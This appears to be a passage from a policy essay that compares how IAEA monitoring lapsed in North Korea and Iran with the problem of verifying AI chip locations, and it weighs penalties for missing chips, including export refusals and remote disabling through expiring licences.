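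In its report of 30 December, the agency said it could re-establish continuity of knowledge only if North Korea let it restore the monitoring equipment and measure the material. Without this, it could no longer verify that no material had been diverted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern".

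North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, almost four years after North Korea cut the first seals. Inspectors returned in 2007 and sealed the plants again, but North Korea had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant in 2008 and ended all cooperation in April 2009.

### Iran withholds recordings, then access

Iran reduced monitoring more gradually. Its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers had given the IAEA more monitoring rights than an ordinary safeguards agreement. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal, Iran withdrew those extra rights. It let the additional cameras keep running, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. IAEA staff serviced the equipment every three months without seeing what it had recorded. The agency hoped to use the recordings to recover continuity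 of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

In June 2021, an incident damaged some of the agency's cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Bloomberg (2021) reported that when inspectors saw the remains in September, one camera was wrecked and its recording unit and storage medium were missing. The incident might have destroyed them, or someone might have taken them. The agency installed new cameras in December but couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

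A year later, Iran asked the agency to remove all the extra equipment: 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. The request did not cover about 40 other cameras, which Iran had to accept under its safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. On 9 June 2022, the IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*).

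By September, more than 12 weeks had passed, and an IAEA report of the same title (2022) set out what recovery would now require. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and the agency would have to check them, test whether the stored recordings were complete and carry out extra inspections. Even then, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors can recount the declared stock, but this won't reveal any centrifuges that Iran built unobserved and hid elsewhere.

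The agency could still inspect the enrichment plants. Shortly before the bombing in June 2025, it confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment activities remained under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. On 12 June, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day.

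In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on its nuclear program. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

The agency's June 2026 report lists 22 declared nuclear facilities, of which 13 were unaffected by the 2025 attacks. Three of the 13 are at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the only site inspectors could visit in the period the report covers. Damage from the attacks therefore can't explain why inspectors lacked access to the other ten. Iran says that continuing military threats make normal inspections impossible.

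The IAEA says it can no longer establish:

- how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form and where
- whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel
- how many centrifuges Iran has, or whether it is making more
- whether Iran has stopped its heavy-water projects.

The missing stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this stock, so it has a good baseline for a recount if Iran lets inspectors in.

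The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, adds that the agency doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the report says the agency is "increasingly concerned". The Associated Press reports that the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

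### What the devices could not do

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The four Western governments behind the resolution called the referral a mandatory step that the Board had postponed to give Iran more time (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, UK Government, 2026). In practice, the Board decides when a case goes to the Council, even where the agency's statute requires a referral.

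The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because both can veto resolutions. After a referral by much the same procedure in 2006, the great powers still agreed, and the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused.

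In North Korea, the cut seals and covered cameras made it clear that monitoring had ended. In Iran, the agency took down the extra cameras itself. The devices had preserved evidence up to that point, but they couldn't keep inspectors in either country or make the Security Council act. Better seals wouldn't have helped, because neither government was trying to hide that it had ended the monitoring.

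In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage similarly argues that a trusted agency could track the largest data centers and establish facts that most governments accept, but that this wouldn't settle what to do about a state that broke the rules. Brundage adds that there may be less time to decide with AI. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, whereas a dangerous change to an AI system might take months or only minutes, and nobody knows yet which.

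### A thousand silent chips

A missed location check is more ambiguous than a seal cut in front of an inspector. The chip may have been smuggled, but there are several innocent explanations.

| Cause | What the verifier might notice | What could settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | A whole hall or building goes silent at once | A new reply when the power returns |
| Blocked network | Many chips stop answering, but the site still uses power | A new reply over another connection |
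| Fault, including a false alarm in the chip's enclosure | One chip or server stops answering | The chip itself, or the manufacturer's confirmation that it received it |
| Retirement | The chip stops answering for good | Proof of destruction, or a new registered owner |
| Smuggling | Any of these patterns | The owner's failure to produce the chip |

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, and 1% of them don't answer in a given month:

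100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 cases a month

The 1% is an assumption, but a plausible one. The published replacement rates for AI chips, from 0.45% to about 9% a year, would mean roughly 40 to 750 failed chips a month, before counting any power or network problems. Owners would have to report planned retirements separately. If they replaced every chip after five years, retirements would average almost 1,700 a month.

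If smugglers took 20 of the 1,000 silent chips, the other 980 would have innocent explanations. The verifier would do best to keep pinging the chips first, since that takes the least effort. It could also group the chips by server and building. With eight chips in a server, 1,000 silent chips might be only 125 servers, and a single power failure might explain dozens of them.

Suppose 1,000 chips go silent and 900 answer again within a week. A new reply, like a recount at a spent-fuel pond, establishes where the chip is now. The verifier then asks the owners about the other 100. If the owners can produce 90 of them, or show that the manufacturer has them, ten cases remain for inspectors to visit. Ten is manageable, but these figures are invented, and a real fleet might leave a much larger share of cases unresolved.

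An owner who has sold a chip to a smuggler will say that it broke, and so will an honest owner whose chip did break. If the verifier accepts such statements without seeing the chips, it will close the smuggling cases along with the rest. If it leaves all 100 cases open each month, it will have 1,200 after a year. The IAEA's standard suggests a workable rule, which is to keep a case open until the owner shows that the chip wasn't diverted. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act takes a similar approach to reporting.

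### Penalties short of switching the chip off

| Response | Who would carry it out | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An inspector, with the owner's or host government's consent | Shows whether the chip is still there | Can't find a chip that has gone |
| Report to the Commerce Department | The licence holder | Starts an investigation and may link cases at different companies | Does nothing unless the department follows it up |
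| Refusal of further exports | The Commerce Department | Cuts off the owner's future supply | Doesn't affect a buyer who already relies on smugglers |
| Loss of software support | The chipmaker | Makes the chips harder to maintain and update | The software already installed keeps working |
| Remote disabling | Whoever controls the chip's permission to run | Stops the chip | Can stop an honest owner's chip by mistake |

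Audits and reports resemble the early steps of the IAEA's procedure. Refusing exports is closer to a sanction, and the Commerce Department can do it without asking the Security Council. Under a policy dating from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents the department from checking a company, the department can start adding the company to its Unverified List 60 days after requesting the check. The company then loses access to exports that would otherwise need no licence. After another 60 days, the department can begin moving it to the much more restrictive Entity List.

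This policy, like the IAEA's standard, depends on what the verifier couldn't establish. The threat of restriction is strongest against a cloud company that wants next year's chips, and the department can lift the restriction once inspectors have visited. The department could apply a similar timetable to silent chips, waiting longer before acting on one missing chip than on a whole missing shipment.

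Withdrawing software support is a weaker penalty for smugglers than it may appear. A buyer in China can keep using an old driver, copy a newer one from someone else and take a broken server to an independent repair shop. An honest company that lost security updates because of a mistaken report could suffer more than the smuggler, since its customers' data would be at greater risk.

### Switching a chip off from afar

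No IAEA seal or camera can stop a reactor. North Korea could still run the plant at Yongbyon after cutting the seals. Under IAEA procedure, inspectors, the Director General, the Board and the Security Council all have a chance to consider the evidence before anyone imposes a penalty. Automatically disabling a chip would remove most of those chances to notice a mistake. The closest nuclear precedent is the Stuxnet computer worm, an act of sabotage widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which may have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009.

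A chip that has lost its network connection can't receive an order to shut down. To stop a smuggled chip that its new owner keeps offline, designers would have to make it require regular permission to run. The chip would hold a signed licence that expired after, say, 30 days, and would stop working if nobody renewed it. The FlexHEG enclosure could include such licences, but the Chip Security Act would not require them.

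An expiring licence could deter buyers who have nothing else to lose. Take a smuggled B300 server at the top asking price of $3.4 million. If a buyer expects to use the server for five years (1,825 days) and values each day equally, a server that stops after 30 days is worth about

$3.4 million × 30 ÷ 1,825 ≈ $56,000

The smuggler would have paid the US price of about $600,000, more than ten times as much. A 90-day licence would raise the value to about $168,000 and a 180-day licence to about $335,000, still well below that price. The estimate is rough because a new chip is worth more in its first year than in its fifth, but it suggests that a licence doesn't have to be short to make resale unprofitable. It also assumes that the buyer can't break the mechanism.

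A long licence would also protect honest owners from errors. In the example with 100,000 chips, disabling every chip that missed one monthly check would stop 20 smuggled chips and 980 legitimate ones. Some of the 980 would already be broken or switched off, but others might be doing useful work behind a blocked network. If the chips renewed a 90-day licence every day, their owner would have almost three months to repair the connection. A failure at the licensing server would be more serious because it could affect the whole fleet, but the server's operator would have just as long to fix it.

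A 90-day licence may be too long against a state or a large developer. About 1,800 smuggled B300 servers could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time, and the developer would keep the model after the chips stopped working. A shorter licence would make such a run harder but give honest owners less time to deal with a fault. A regulator would have to decide whether its main aim was to prevent resale or a single large training run.

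Whatever the licence length, a government that controlled renewals could threaten to stop another country's chips during a trade dispute, even if every chip was where it should be. Governments already worry about how others will use monitoring data. The Associated Press reports that Iran complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential. A state with such worries would find a device that could also stop its computers even harder to accept than monitoring alone.

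Several governments could share control of licence renewals, but the result would depend on how many had to sign. Suppose three governments hold keys. If any one of them can renew a licence, a chip stops only when all three refuse, so one friendly government can protect a cheater, as a veto can in the Security Council. If all three must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. If two must sign, no government can keep a chip running or stop it alone.

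Refusing further exports seems the better penalty for licensed buyers, because they have future orders to lose and the Commerce Department can correct a mistake before it does much harm. Disabling chips would add most against buyers beyond the reach of US law, but those buyers are also free to spend months attacking the disabling mechanism. Without independent tests showing that the mechanism could withstand such attacks, honest owners would risk a shutdown for an uncertain effect on smuggling.
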